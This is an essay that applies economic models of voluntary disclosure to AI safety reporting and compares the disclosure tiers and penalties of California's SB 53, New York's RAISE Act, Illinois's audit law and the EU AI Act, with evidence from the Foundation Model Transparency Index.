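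Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who can withhold data about a product but can't misreport it. The buyer responds with what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything withheld is very unfavourable, so the salesman does best to disclose everything.

Both papers assume that buyers can trust what the seller says or easily check it. Grossman excludes claims that nobody can verify, such as a doctor's boast of being the best ulcer doctor in the world. A developer's statement that its AI model is safe has the same problem. A score on a named virology test is closer to a claim buyers can check, provided outsiders can run the test.

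Grossman also considers products whose quality is hard to verify but whose breakdowns are easy to see. Sellers of these products can offer a full warranty instead of disclosing quality, and buyers become suspicious of a seller who offers less. Warranties probably wouldn't help much with AI harms that fall on strangers, because a warranty compensates the buyer, and a buyer who doesn't expect to suffer the harm has little reason to ask for one.

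### Why some sellers stay silent

The simplest reason is the cost of disclosure, which Smith credits Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983) with adding to the argument. A seller whose news is only slightly better than the average silent seller's won't pay much to reveal it. The silent group then includes mediocre sellers as well as bad ones, so buyers no longer assume the worst, and silence does less harm to everyone in the group. The cost may be an auditor's bill or the value of the information to a competitor. For an AI developer, it could include the risk that a detailed account of its safeguards helps someone get around them.

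Buyers may also doubt whether the seller has any information to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, which would move the share price but wouldn't change the company's future earnings. In the resulting model, some managers have no information and can't prove it, so managers with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for them.

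Suppose that disclosure is free and that 25 of 100 AI developers have not tested their models. Buyers know this proportion but can't tell which developers have tested. Expected harm is spread evenly from 0 to 100 in both groups. Under the formula in Smith's notes, the 50 tested developers with the lowest harm disclose and the other 25 stay silent. The silent group then has 25 untested developers averaging 50 and 25 tested ones averaging about 83, so buyers expect a harm of about 67 from any silent developer. Tested developers with results worse than 67, the worst third, are better off staying silent because buyers can't distinguish them from the quarter of developers that haven't tested.

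Fewer developers can hide their results if outsiders know who has run the tests. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* shows that companies withhold less as investors become more likely to know whether a company has received information. By analogy, a rule that made developers list the tests they had run, without the results, could lead them to disclose some of the results too. But these calculations take the number of uninformed sellers as given, whereas a developer can choose to stay uninformed by not testing.

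A company may also not know what its audience wants to hear, a case that *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) considers. A high score on a biology test might attract drug companies but alarm regulators. If a developer can't tell which reaction will dominate, there is no single best result to start the unraveling.

### When buyers bear only part of the harm

All of these arguments assume that the buyer cares about whatever the seller is hiding. A customer of a dangerous AI model may lose nothing if the model helps a third party to make a weapon. The *priced share*, written λ, is the fraction of a model's expected harm that its buyers, investors or insurers bear and so charge the developer for. For an ordinary share, λ is close to 1. (A later section covers the evidence on how large it is for AI.)

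Putting λ into the standard calculation shows how much disclosure to expect. This is an inference from the economists' models, since none of those named here applied their work to AI safety. Suppose each developer knows the expected harm *h* from its AI model, and *h* is uniformly distributed from 0 to *H* across developers. Disclosing *h* costs the developer *c*. Buyers would pay *V* for a harmless model and *V* − λ*h* for one whose expected harm they know to be *h*.

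1. Developers with harm below some threshold *t* disclose, and the rest stay silent.
2. Buyers can't tell the silent developers apart. They know only that the harm lies between *t* and *H*, with an average of (*t* + *H*)/2, so they pay *V* − λ(*t* + *H*)/2.
3. A developer exactly at the threshold does equally well either way, so *V* − λ*t* − *c* = *V* − λ(*t* + *H*)/2.
4. Solving for the threshold gives *t* = *H* − 2*c*/λ. Since harm ranges evenly from 0 to *H*, the share of developers that disclose is *t*/*H*, or **1 − 2*c*/(λ*H*)**. If this is negative, nobody discloses.

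The table takes a maximum expected harm of $100 million and a disclosure cost of $10 million.

| Priced share (λ) | Developers that disclose | Average expected harm among the silent | Silent developers' share of all expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | $90 million | 36% |
| 0.5 | 60% | $80 million | 64% |
| 0.25 | 20% | $60 million | 96% |
| 0.2 or less | 0% | $50 million | 100% |

Halving λ has the same effect as doubling the cost of disclosure. The last column is more worrying than the second, because the silent developers are always the most dangerous. At λ = 0.5, the 40% of developers that don't disclose account for nearly two-thirds of the expected harm.

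Some developers could disclose even at a low λ if the potential harm is very large and publishing is cheap, because the formula depends on how λ*H* compares with *c*. If the worst model had an expected harm of $1 billion and disclosure still cost $10 million, some developers would disclose at any λ above 0.02, and 80% would at λ = 0.1. But this is unreliable because the largest harms would exceed anything a developer or its insurer could pay, so λ is probably smallest where *H* is biggest. Disclosure may also cost more when the news is worse, since admitting to a dangerous result invites lawsuits and attention from regulators. In the table's λ = 0.5 case, if each extra $10 million of admitted harm added $1 million to the cost, the share disclosing would fall from 60% to about 43%.

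Dye's work describes a different kind of hiding. If disclosure is free and some developers haven't tested, the same worst third stays silent at any λ above zero, because a smaller λ reduces the discounts for silence and bad news equally.

### Adding a penalty for silence

A gate, such as Rule 15c2-11, makes silence costly in another way. Let *P* be what a developer loses by staying silent, beyond the lower price that buyers offer. For an OTC company, *P* would be the value of its public quote. A developer that discloses pays *c* but avoids losing *P*, so its net cost is *c* − *P*. The share that discloses becomes 1 − 2(*c* − *P*)/(λ*H*).

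With the table's numbers and a penalty of $5 million, the share of developers that disclose rises from 80% to 90% at λ = 1 and from zero to 50% at λ = 0.2, but stays at zero at λ = 0.1. Once the penalty reaches $10 million, the full cost of disclosure, every developer discloses, regardless of λ. So a gate can work even when buyers don't care at all about the harm, as long as the developer values what it would lose.

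The penalty can be much smaller than the harm. In this example, $10 million is enough to make a developer reveal an expected harm of $100 million, because the penalty only has to exceed the cost of publishing. This is an advantage of gates if disclosure is the only aim. But gates also require little, since a developer can publish bad results and still release the model.

The 2021 change to Rule 15c2-11 in effect raised *P* and left λ unchanged. At the working companies that still stayed silent, the decision-makers evidently judged *P* to be lower than *c*. A gate therefore has to deny something that the people in charge want for themselves or for the company.

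The effect of a penalty also depends on who receives it. If a silent developer had to pay *P* to its customers, they would be willing to pay *P* more for its model, and the two amounts would cancel out. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) finds that a seller who must compensate buyers if caught concealing an estimate of an asset's value discloses *less* often as the damages or the chance of getting caught rises. A likely reason is that buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset that comes with no information. Losing a quote does not raise the price in this way, because buyers receive nothing from the penalty.

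### What the formula leaves out

The calculation assumes that developers tell the truth. Grossman could justify this assumption by pointing to laws against lying and facts that anyone can check after the sale. But outsiders often can't rerun a developer's safety evaluations, especially those done on an unreleased version of the model. If a developer can publish a false result at no risk, a gate will produce uninformative documents.

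It also assumes that everyone knows the cost of disclosure. If buyers think publishing is expensive for a developer, they will read less into its silence, so developers have a reason to exaggerate the cost.

The formula measures harm on a single scale, but a real AI model might be safe in biology and dangerous in cybersecurity. Milgrom analysed a related problem in which the buyer can take in only some of the seller's data, so the seller reports as many of the most favourable results as the buyer can absorb. A rational buyer assumes that every missing result is no better than the worst one reported, but still doesn't learn what the missing results were. For example, a system card could truthfully report 30 reassuring test results out of 50 and omit the 20 least favourable.

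The formula also leaves out the quality of what developers publish, because in it each developer discloses *h* exactly or not at all. In practice, a developer facing a gate can reduce *c* by publishing the least detailed document that qualifies. A gate therefore needs a minimum standard, and that standard will largely determine what readers learn. Stock markets can at least rely on established accounting standards for this.

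Smith notes that managers disclose bad news more often than models like this formula can explain. They may want a reputation for candour, or fear that investors will sue if the news comes out later. An AI developer might publish an alarming result for similar reasons.

### Whether buyers notice silence

Unraveling also needs buyers who treat silence as bad news. Brendel's review of field and laboratory studies found that buyers systematically fail to do this, especially in more complex markets, while sellers mostly behave rationally. For example, *Disclosure paternalism* points out that a restaurant's hygiene grade is verifiable, the owner knows it, and posting it costs almost nothing. Diners bear the risk themselves, so λ is close to 1. Yet many restaurants did not post their grades until the law required it, and health outcomes improved afterwards.

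Suppose careless buyers treat a silent developer as average, with an expected harm of *H*/2, instead of asking why it is silent. A developer then discloses only if its harm is below *H*/2 − *c*/λ. This halves the share that discloses at every value of λ, from 80% to 40% at λ = 1 and from 60% to 30% at λ = 0.5.

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, tested how people choose among AI systems whose quality is hidden. Each of the 330 participants made 30 decisions: ten on whether a skin image showed cancer, ten on whether to approve a loan, and ten on whether a hotel review was genuine. Each time, they could decide themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems, and they earned 30 coins for a correct answer. Good systems were right 90% of the time, and bad ones, called "lemons", 15% of the time. The researchers expected participants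 to be right about 55% of the time without AI.

Each participant faced a market with three, six or nine lemons among the ten systems, and was not told how many. The systems changed after every decision, so nobody could find a good one and stick with it. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Under partial disclosure, participants also saw an accuracy rating. A low rating always meant a lemon, but a third of the lemons had a high rating because their weakness was in their training data. Under full disclosure, which the researchers tested only in the market with nine lemons, participants also saw the quality of that data and could identify the one good system with certainty.

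Participants with no information adjusted too little to the quality of the market. They overestimated the number of lemons when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine, and their guesses did not improve much with experience. Participants in the groups with no or partial disclosure delegated about 60% of decisions when three systems were lemons and about a third when nine were, even though a system picked at random from the nine-lemon market would be right less than a quarter of the time.

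Partial disclosure didn't change how often people delegated, but it helped them choose better systems. People could earn up to 300 coins per task, and partial disclosure raised their earnings by about 36 coins in the market with three lemons and 24 in the market with six. With nine lemons, the gain was 8 coins, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Much of the difference comes from how many of the highly rated systems are good. With six lemons, two-thirds of them are, so following the ratings gives the right answer 65% of the time. With nine, only a quarter are, and someone who trusts a high rating would do better to decide alone.

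Full disclosure raised earnings by 91 coins per task compared with no disclosure. But even when participants could see which system was right 90% of the time, they delegated only 58% of decisions, which cost them around 20% of their potential earnings. Erlei and colleagues suggest that overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust of AI may explain this.

The experiment supports simple labels but casts doubt on unraveling. People used a clear warning when they had one, but without it many kept choosing from a market that they should have left, even though they bore the whole loss themselves. However, the researchers fixed both the price and the amount of disclosure, so no seller chose to be silent and participants had no reason to infer anything from missing information. The study therefore can't show whether developers would disclose, or how customers would react to one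 developer that published nothing while its rivals published a lot. The stakes were also small, and a company buying an AI system for its staff would presumably take more care.

### Benefits to people who buy nothing

Careful buyers would not solve the problem of spillovers, since they pay only for what disclosure is worth to them. *Forcing Firms to Talk* (Admati and Pfleiderer, 2000) models companies that choose how precise a disclosure to make. Greater precision costs more, but it has value to both the company and society. When each company chooses for itself, the result is often inefficient. Companies in emerging markets, for example, pay more for capital because they release too little information, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Corporate disclosure how much regulation is useful*.

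An AI developer could face a similar choice. Suppose publishing a safety evaluation costs $10 million and raises what customers will pay by $6 million. The developer would keep it private. Publication might also be worth $20 million to others, if other developers could use the method to find the same fault in their own models and hospitals could prepare for a risk that the evaluation revealed. Publishing would then be worthwhile overall, but the developer's prices would not reflect most of the gain.

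The case for requiring disclosure on these grounds is weaker than it may seem. Admati and Pfleiderer find that requiring a minimum level of precision improves welfare in some cases but not others, and that the same is true of subsidies. In the λ = 1 row of the table, 80% of developers spend $10 million each on disclosure, but the average price of a model is the same as if nobody had disclosed, because the safer developers' gains come entirely from the discount on the silent ones. Smith makes this point about companies in general, and adds that they would prefer to commit in advance to never disclosing. The spending is worthwhile for society only if the information changes someone's decision, such as whether to release a dangerous model.

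Some evidence suggests that disclosure to investors can protect people who are not investors. *Disclosure paternalism* describes a 2017 study in which Christensen and colleagues examined mining companies that had to start reporting workplace accidents in their financial statements. Accident rates and productivity both fell, even though the companies had already been reporting the same accidents in other filings. The miners at risk may have owned no shares. But investors had some reason of their own to care, because a mine accident stops production and can lead to claims against the company.

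## The tiers in AI safety disclosure law

Since 2025, California, New York and Illinois have passed AI safety laws that require developers to make disclosures. These laws target harm that mostly falls on third parties. Mining investors had some reason of their own to care about accidents, but the AI laws don't depend on anyone having such a reason.

Under SB 53, a *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft, or evading the control of its developer or user. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill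 No. 53* (2025) does not count a fall in the value of a company's shares as damage, so the definition excludes the kind of loss that stock-market disclosure is meant to help people avoid.

### Three tiers in California

SB 53 sorts developers by the computation used to train their models and by their revenue. A *frontier developer* has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. A *large frontier developer* is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

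Under SB 53, **large frontier developers** must publish a safety framework covering ten subjects. These include how the developer decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Each developer sets its own danger thresholds and writes its own standard, but it breaks the law if it doesn't follow that standard. It must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification.

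A large developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases each new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and any other steps taken under the framework. A system card with this information is enough.

**Other frontier developers** must also publish a transparency report, but theirs needs only seven items: the developer's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, its languages, its types of output, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A developer with $400 million in revenue could publish everything SB 53 requires without saying whether it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities.

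**Developers with no model above 10^26 operations** owe nothing under the act, however large their revenue.

Some information goes only to California's Office of Emergency Services. Frontier developers of any size must report a *critical safety incident* to the office within 15 days of discovering it. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk, as well as theft of model weights or loss of control of a model when either causes death or injury. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

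Large developers also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

### A tier with duties but no fine

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation for "a large frontier developer" that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or violates its own framework. The section mentions no other kind of developer. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty.

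SB 53 therefore imposes duties on smaller frontier developers but sets no penalty for breaching them. These developers must publish the short transparency report, report critical incidents and avoid materially misleading the public about catastrophic risk. The summary at the head of the bill is easy to misread on this point because it mentions a civil penalty for noncompliance but omits that the penalty applies only to large developers.

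These developers can still face lawsuits. An employee who suffers retaliation for reporting a danger can sue a frontier developer of any size and recover legal fees. SB 53 also leaves other laws in place, so the Attorney General might seek a fine under California's general ban on unlawful business practices, though the legislature could have written such a fine directly into the act.

For large developers, $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. In the last section's calculation, the fine would be part of *P*, the penalty for silence. With a disclosure cost of $10 million, a maximum expected harm of $100 million and a priced share of 0.5, a $1 million fine that was certain to be imposed would only raise the proportion of developers that disclose from 60% to 64%. But summarising assessments a developer has already done probably costs far less than $10 million. If it costs less than $1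 million, the fine alone makes publishing worthwhile.

The fine is less likely to make developers candid. Admitting to an alarming result could cost a developer much more than $1 million in lost business, and SB 53 doesn't penalise statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer with something to hide may find it cheaper to publish a vague summary than to publish nothing.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

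New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stricter than SB 53, but amendments brought it much closer. The governor signed the original in December 2025 and the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, lawmakers stopped defining large developers by computation and adopted California's $500 million revenue test. They also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one.

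The amending bill, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies most of SB 53's wording, including the limits on who can be fined for failing to publish. It gives frontier developers 72 hours to report a critical incident, instead of SB 53's 15 days. A large developer needs the agreement of a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services to report on internal use less often than every three months.

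From 1 January 2027, the act also bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. This resembles Rule 15c2-11 more than anything in SB 53 does, because a developer needs the filing to do business. But the statement covers the developer's names, addresses, major owners and contact people, and nothing about safety. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or about $365,000 a year, plus any unpaid share of the office's running costs. A company with $500 million in revenue could pay that indefinitely. The office can add further reporting or publication requirements by regulation.

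The Illinois act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, is the first to require annual independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, sets out the audit rules. The developer pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the findings. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports whether the developer has substantially complied, where it has deviated and how good its internal controls are. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* confirms that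 a large developer must publicly post a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

An Illinois auditor checks whether a developer follows the act and the developer's own framework, and does not have to decide whether the model is safe. OTC Markets Group's reviews are similarly limited, since a failing business passes if its report is complete. However, a company loses its place on OTCQB if its auditor won't vouch for its accounts. In Illinois, a developer with a bad audit has to publish it and may face a fine, but can keep selling its model.

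The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The act has no revenue test. Providers of such models have to evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. These duties began in August 2025, though models already on the market by then have until August 2027. The act as adopted lets the European Commission fine providers from August 2026.

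A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply. Signatories send the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model. They have to publish summaries of these documents only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The EU regulator thus gets much more information than the public, whereas SB 53 requires a large developer to publish its framework and a summary of its results in every case.

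| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation threshold | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^25 |
| Revenue threshold for the fullest duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| Public safety documents | Framework; summary of risk assessments | The same | The same, plus a redacted audit report | Summaries, where necessary |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
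| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | From January 2027 | From January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | In force |

Only large frontier developers face the fines listed for the three states. Because of the revenue threshold, the same developer can also fall into different tiers in the US and the EU. A developer with $400 million in revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations does not have to publish safety results in California, but has all the systemic-risk duties in the EU.

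### Proposals in Congress

Three frontier AI bills are before Congress, and they differ in who would receive the information. The FRONTIER Act most resembles the state laws. Its July 2026 version had three tiers, defined partly by spending, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The threshold for frontier developers was again 10^26 operations. Large developers had revenue above $50 million and had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over 36 months. Very large developers had revenue above $5 billion and had spent at least $10 billion. The duties included model cards (similar to system cards) and risk-management frameworks, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte.

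*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the July bill, describes a public register of the large and very large developers. It also says developers would have had to report stolen weights, loss of control or a model deceiving its developer, even if nobody was hurt. Under SB 53, a stolen model is a critical incident only if someone dies or is injured. Trahan released a summary of a revised bill on 19 November, so some of the July bill's details may have changed.

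The other two bills are mainly about disclosure to the government and to assessors. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that the MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, with independent organisations verifying it. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. A developer could not easily stay silent towards an evaluator working in its offices, but the public might learn no more than it does now.

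A federal law could also override, or *preempt*, the state tiers. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticized the July version of the FRONTIER Act because it would have done this. As of 4 December, none of the three bills would preempt stronger state laws, according to Hashim and colleagues.

In an executive order of 11 December 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). An executive order can't repeal a state statute by itself, and SB 53 gives way only to the extent that federal law preempts it. The state tiers stand for now, and Davis Wright Tremaine regards the three laws together as a de facto national standard,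 since developers will want to operate in all three states.

### Why a developer cannot climb to a better market

The AI tiers somewhat resemble the OTC tiers. The pairing in this table is an inference. It uses California's law because that is the only one of the three state laws already in force.

| OTC tier and what the company publishes | What it loses by stopping | Nearest AI tier and what the developer publishes | What it risks by stopping |
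|---|---|---|---|
| OTCQX and OTCQB: audited annual accounts, quarterly or interim reports, material news | Its tier | Large frontier developer: safety framework, and a summary of risk assessments with each release | A fine of up to $1 million per violation |
| OTCID: annual and quarterly or interim reports, sometimes unaudited | Its tier | Other frontier developer: basic product facts with each release | No fine under SB 53 |
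| Pink Limited: the minimum under Rule 15c2-11 | Its public quote | No counterpart | – |
| Expert Market and grey market: nothing | Nothing further | Developer with no model above 10^26 operations: nothing | Nothing |

The most important difference, shown in the third row, is that a company on the OTC market eventually loses its public quote if it stops publishing disclosures, while no step in California's AI tiers takes away a developer's access to customers.

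AI developers also have nothing to gain by moving up a tier. An OTC company can choose to publish more and earn a label that investors value. Suppose a small AI developer trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations and publishes a system card as thorough as any large developer's. It stays in the bottom tier, because the tier depends on computation and revenue. The California Legislature's drafters included a line encouraging frontier developers to match or exceed industry best practice, but attached no label or benefit to doing so. Large and small developers also sell through the same websites and cloud services, so a small developer has no better venue to move up to.

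A developer enters a higher AI tier by growing, and then faces more duties and a possible fine. This makes the AI tiers more like the SEC's registration thresholds, which bind a company whether or not it wants to report, than like OTCQX and OTCID. The 1964 amendments, which most companies complied with, are therefore a better guide to how large AI developers will respond than the 2021 rule change. The earlier prediction that few developers will move up doesn't apply to these legal tiers, though it could still hold for what developers publish voluntarily.

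SB 53 uses a developer's revenue from the previous calendar year, so a developer with a frontier model and revenue of $100 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 would not become a large frontier developer until January 2028. In the meantime, it could release several models without publishing a risk assessment. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would cover some such companies sooner, since a fast-growing developer usually spends heavily before it earns much.

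A developer's duties also depend on release and jurisdiction. OTC companies report on a fixed schedule, but an AI developer's transparency report is due only when it makes a model available to outsiders. (A later section covers models that developers keep in-house.) New York's act applies to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state, while SB 53 doesn't specify how close a developer's connection to California must be. Rule 15c2-11 avoids much of the difficulty of jurisdiction because it binds American brokers, whom the SEC can regulate even when the issuer is abroad. States have no such intermediary to regulate when a foreign developer posts its model weights online for anyone to download.

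### What stays confidential

OTC companies can't satisfy Rule 15c2-11 by sending their accounts to a regulator confidentially, because the information is meant for investors. But AI developers send some of their most important safety information only to the state.

One reason is that the information can be dangerous. If testers found that a model could guide a beginner through three of the five hardest steps in making a pathogen, publishing the names of those steps would show attackers where the model could help and where they would need other help. A detailed account of how testers got past the model's safeguards would be worse, at least until the developer fixed the weakness. A company's accounts may help its competitors, but they rarely help anyone physically harm other people.

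SB 53 lets developers redact published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. But the developer initially decides what to remove, and the act doesn't require anyone to approve that decision. Trade secrets are the most worrying ground, since a developer could plausibly claim that much of its testing method is a trade secret.

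Illinois partly addresses this problem, because the auditor sees the unredacted documents. But the Senate's text entitles the state's emergency agency and Attorney General only to a version of the audit report with the permitted redactions.

California exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risk from its public records law. The Legislature found that releasing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. From 1 January 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. There are so few large frontier developers that the office may have to be vague to keep them anonymous. New York's first such report is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

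Besides the danger of misuse, there are other reasonable arguments for confidential reporting. Someone who has no dealings with a developer can't do much with its risk assessment, whereas an agency can warn hospitals or the federal government. Confidentiality also makes bad news easier to admit, because customers and competitors don't see it. A developer might tell a regulator about a near miss that it would leave out of a system card.

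A confidential report has no effect on customers, investors or insurers, so it can't raise the priced share. Its value depends on what the recipient does with it. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services review incident reports and pass them on to other authorities, but doesn't give it the power to stop a release. Outsiders also can't tell whether the office has noticed a problem and done nothing.

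*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy. Under the law, it says, developers design their own safety practices and government bodies check their claims. On this view, confidential reports are useful even if they have no immediate consequences. But California would need enough expertise to check them, and *Trust but Verify* concludes that the state has to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

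### Whether to exempt smaller developers

The main argument for exempting smaller developers is that compliance would take a larger share of their income, just as an audit does for a small OTC company. Writing a framework, testing for catastrophic risks and hiring outside evaluators require much the same staff however many customers a developer has. If these costs kept new companies out, the largest developers would face less competition, which could leave safety in the hands of even fewer companies.

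The exemption also directs attention to where the danger is probably greatest, because new dangerous capabilities should usually appear first in the most advanced models, which only a few companies can afford to train. The California Legislature gave this as its reason, saying it wanted to alert the public to risks from "the very most advanced" systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

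The best counterargument comes from the same list of findings, in which lawmakers accepted that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that further legislation may then be necessary. A model's danger depends on what it can do, and developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computation. If the computation threshold stays fixed, the models exempt from disclosure therefore become more capable every year.

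A capable model can fall far below SB 53's training-compute threshold. In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 and reported results close to those of leading American models of the time. The model uses 37 billion parameters for each token (a fragment of text) and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, its main training run took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold.

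This also complicates the argument about competition. A large developer has to publish its risk assessments, while a rival with a similarly capable but more efficiently trained model does not. The rival saves money and avoids disclosing bad results. Customers might prefer the developer that publishes more, but only if they notice and care. A small company that downloads a frontier model and removes its safeguards probably has no disclosure duties either, since SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the computation it has itself used or intends to use.

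Exempting small developers from the full framework seems sensible, but the 10^26 threshold is a poor guide to which models are harmless. California's Department of Technology has to recommend any updates to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. Under its instructions, it should favour criteria that are simple, that developers can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. Computation meets the first two requirements fairly well. Capability is more relevant to the danger, but nobody can be certain of a model's capabilities until someone has tested it, and the exempted developers have no duty to test.

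A cheaper option would be to require smaller developers to disclose which safety evaluations they have run, if any, without requiring them to run more. OTC markets make a similar compromise when they let small companies file unaudited accounts. In Dye's 1985 model, managers can withhold bad news because investors are unsure which managers have any information. A public list of tests would reduce that uncertainty, though it could also discourage some developers from testing unless customers treated an empty list as a bad sign.

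## What AI developers publish on each tier

SB 53 requires the most from large frontier developers and nothing from companies whose models fall below its computation threshold. In a broad survey of what AI companies disclosed before the act took effect, openness didn't match these tiers. Most of the best-known frontier developers ranked in the middle, behind three companies that the act probably doesn't cover.

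### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A *foundation model* is a large general-purpose model that can be adapted for many products. Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored the companies that make these models on how much they disclose. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Thirty-four concern what went into the model, such as data and computation, 30 concern the model itself, including its risks, and 36 concern its use after release. Companies earn points for disclosure, so reporting an alarming test result earns as much as reporting a reassuring one.

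The researchers contacted 23 companies, and seven sent in reports on their own practices. For six others, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, the researchers gathered public information themselves, with some help from an AI agent. Two people independently scored each indicator and agreed 89% of the time. Companies could then contest their scores or disclose more, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

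The final average was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66), two smaller companies that sell AI to businesses, came next. xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last with 14. OpenAI's score fell by 14 points, Meta's by 29 and Mistral's by 37.

These falls probably overstate how much information companies withdrew, because only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same between the two editions. Another 36 were modified, and 55 are new. Wan and colleagues also deliberately made some indicators stricter. A company could once earn a point for a description as vague as "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have. Mistral's score also fell because it did not write its own report in 2025. It had written one in 2024, when companies could earn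 points by including previously unpublished information.

But some of the retreat is real. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the computation and energy used for its model, but in 2025 it did not, even though it was one of the top scorers. The best evidence is the drop in participation, which doesn't depend on the choice of indicators. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, reports that 74% of contacted companies agreed to submit a report in 2024 and 30% in 2025. One company that declined said its team was too busy. There does not seem to be a 2026 edition yet.

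The index resembles the Pink Sheets labels of 2007, since the only penalty for a low score is some embarrassment. The stock-market evidence suggested that many companies would stay silent under such labels, and the index results fit that fairly well. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one.

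The index has still had some effect on participating companies. In 2024, they published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. In 2025, eight of the 13 companies described how they protect their model weights from theft, some for the first time because of the index.

### Why companies that sell to businesses publish more

The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) averaged 68. The seven that sell to both businesses and consumers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, averaged about 30. Meta and Midjourney, the two that Wan and colleagues class as consumer companies, averaged about 22.

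Their explanation is that a business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of that model's risks. A bank that uses a model to answer customers' questions will want to know whether the model gives biased answers and whether the developer trained it on pirated books. IBM advertises its models partly on this basis. An ordinary chatbot user could do little with the same information. In the earlier formula, the priced share (λ) is higher for business customers, so they give developers more reason to disclose.

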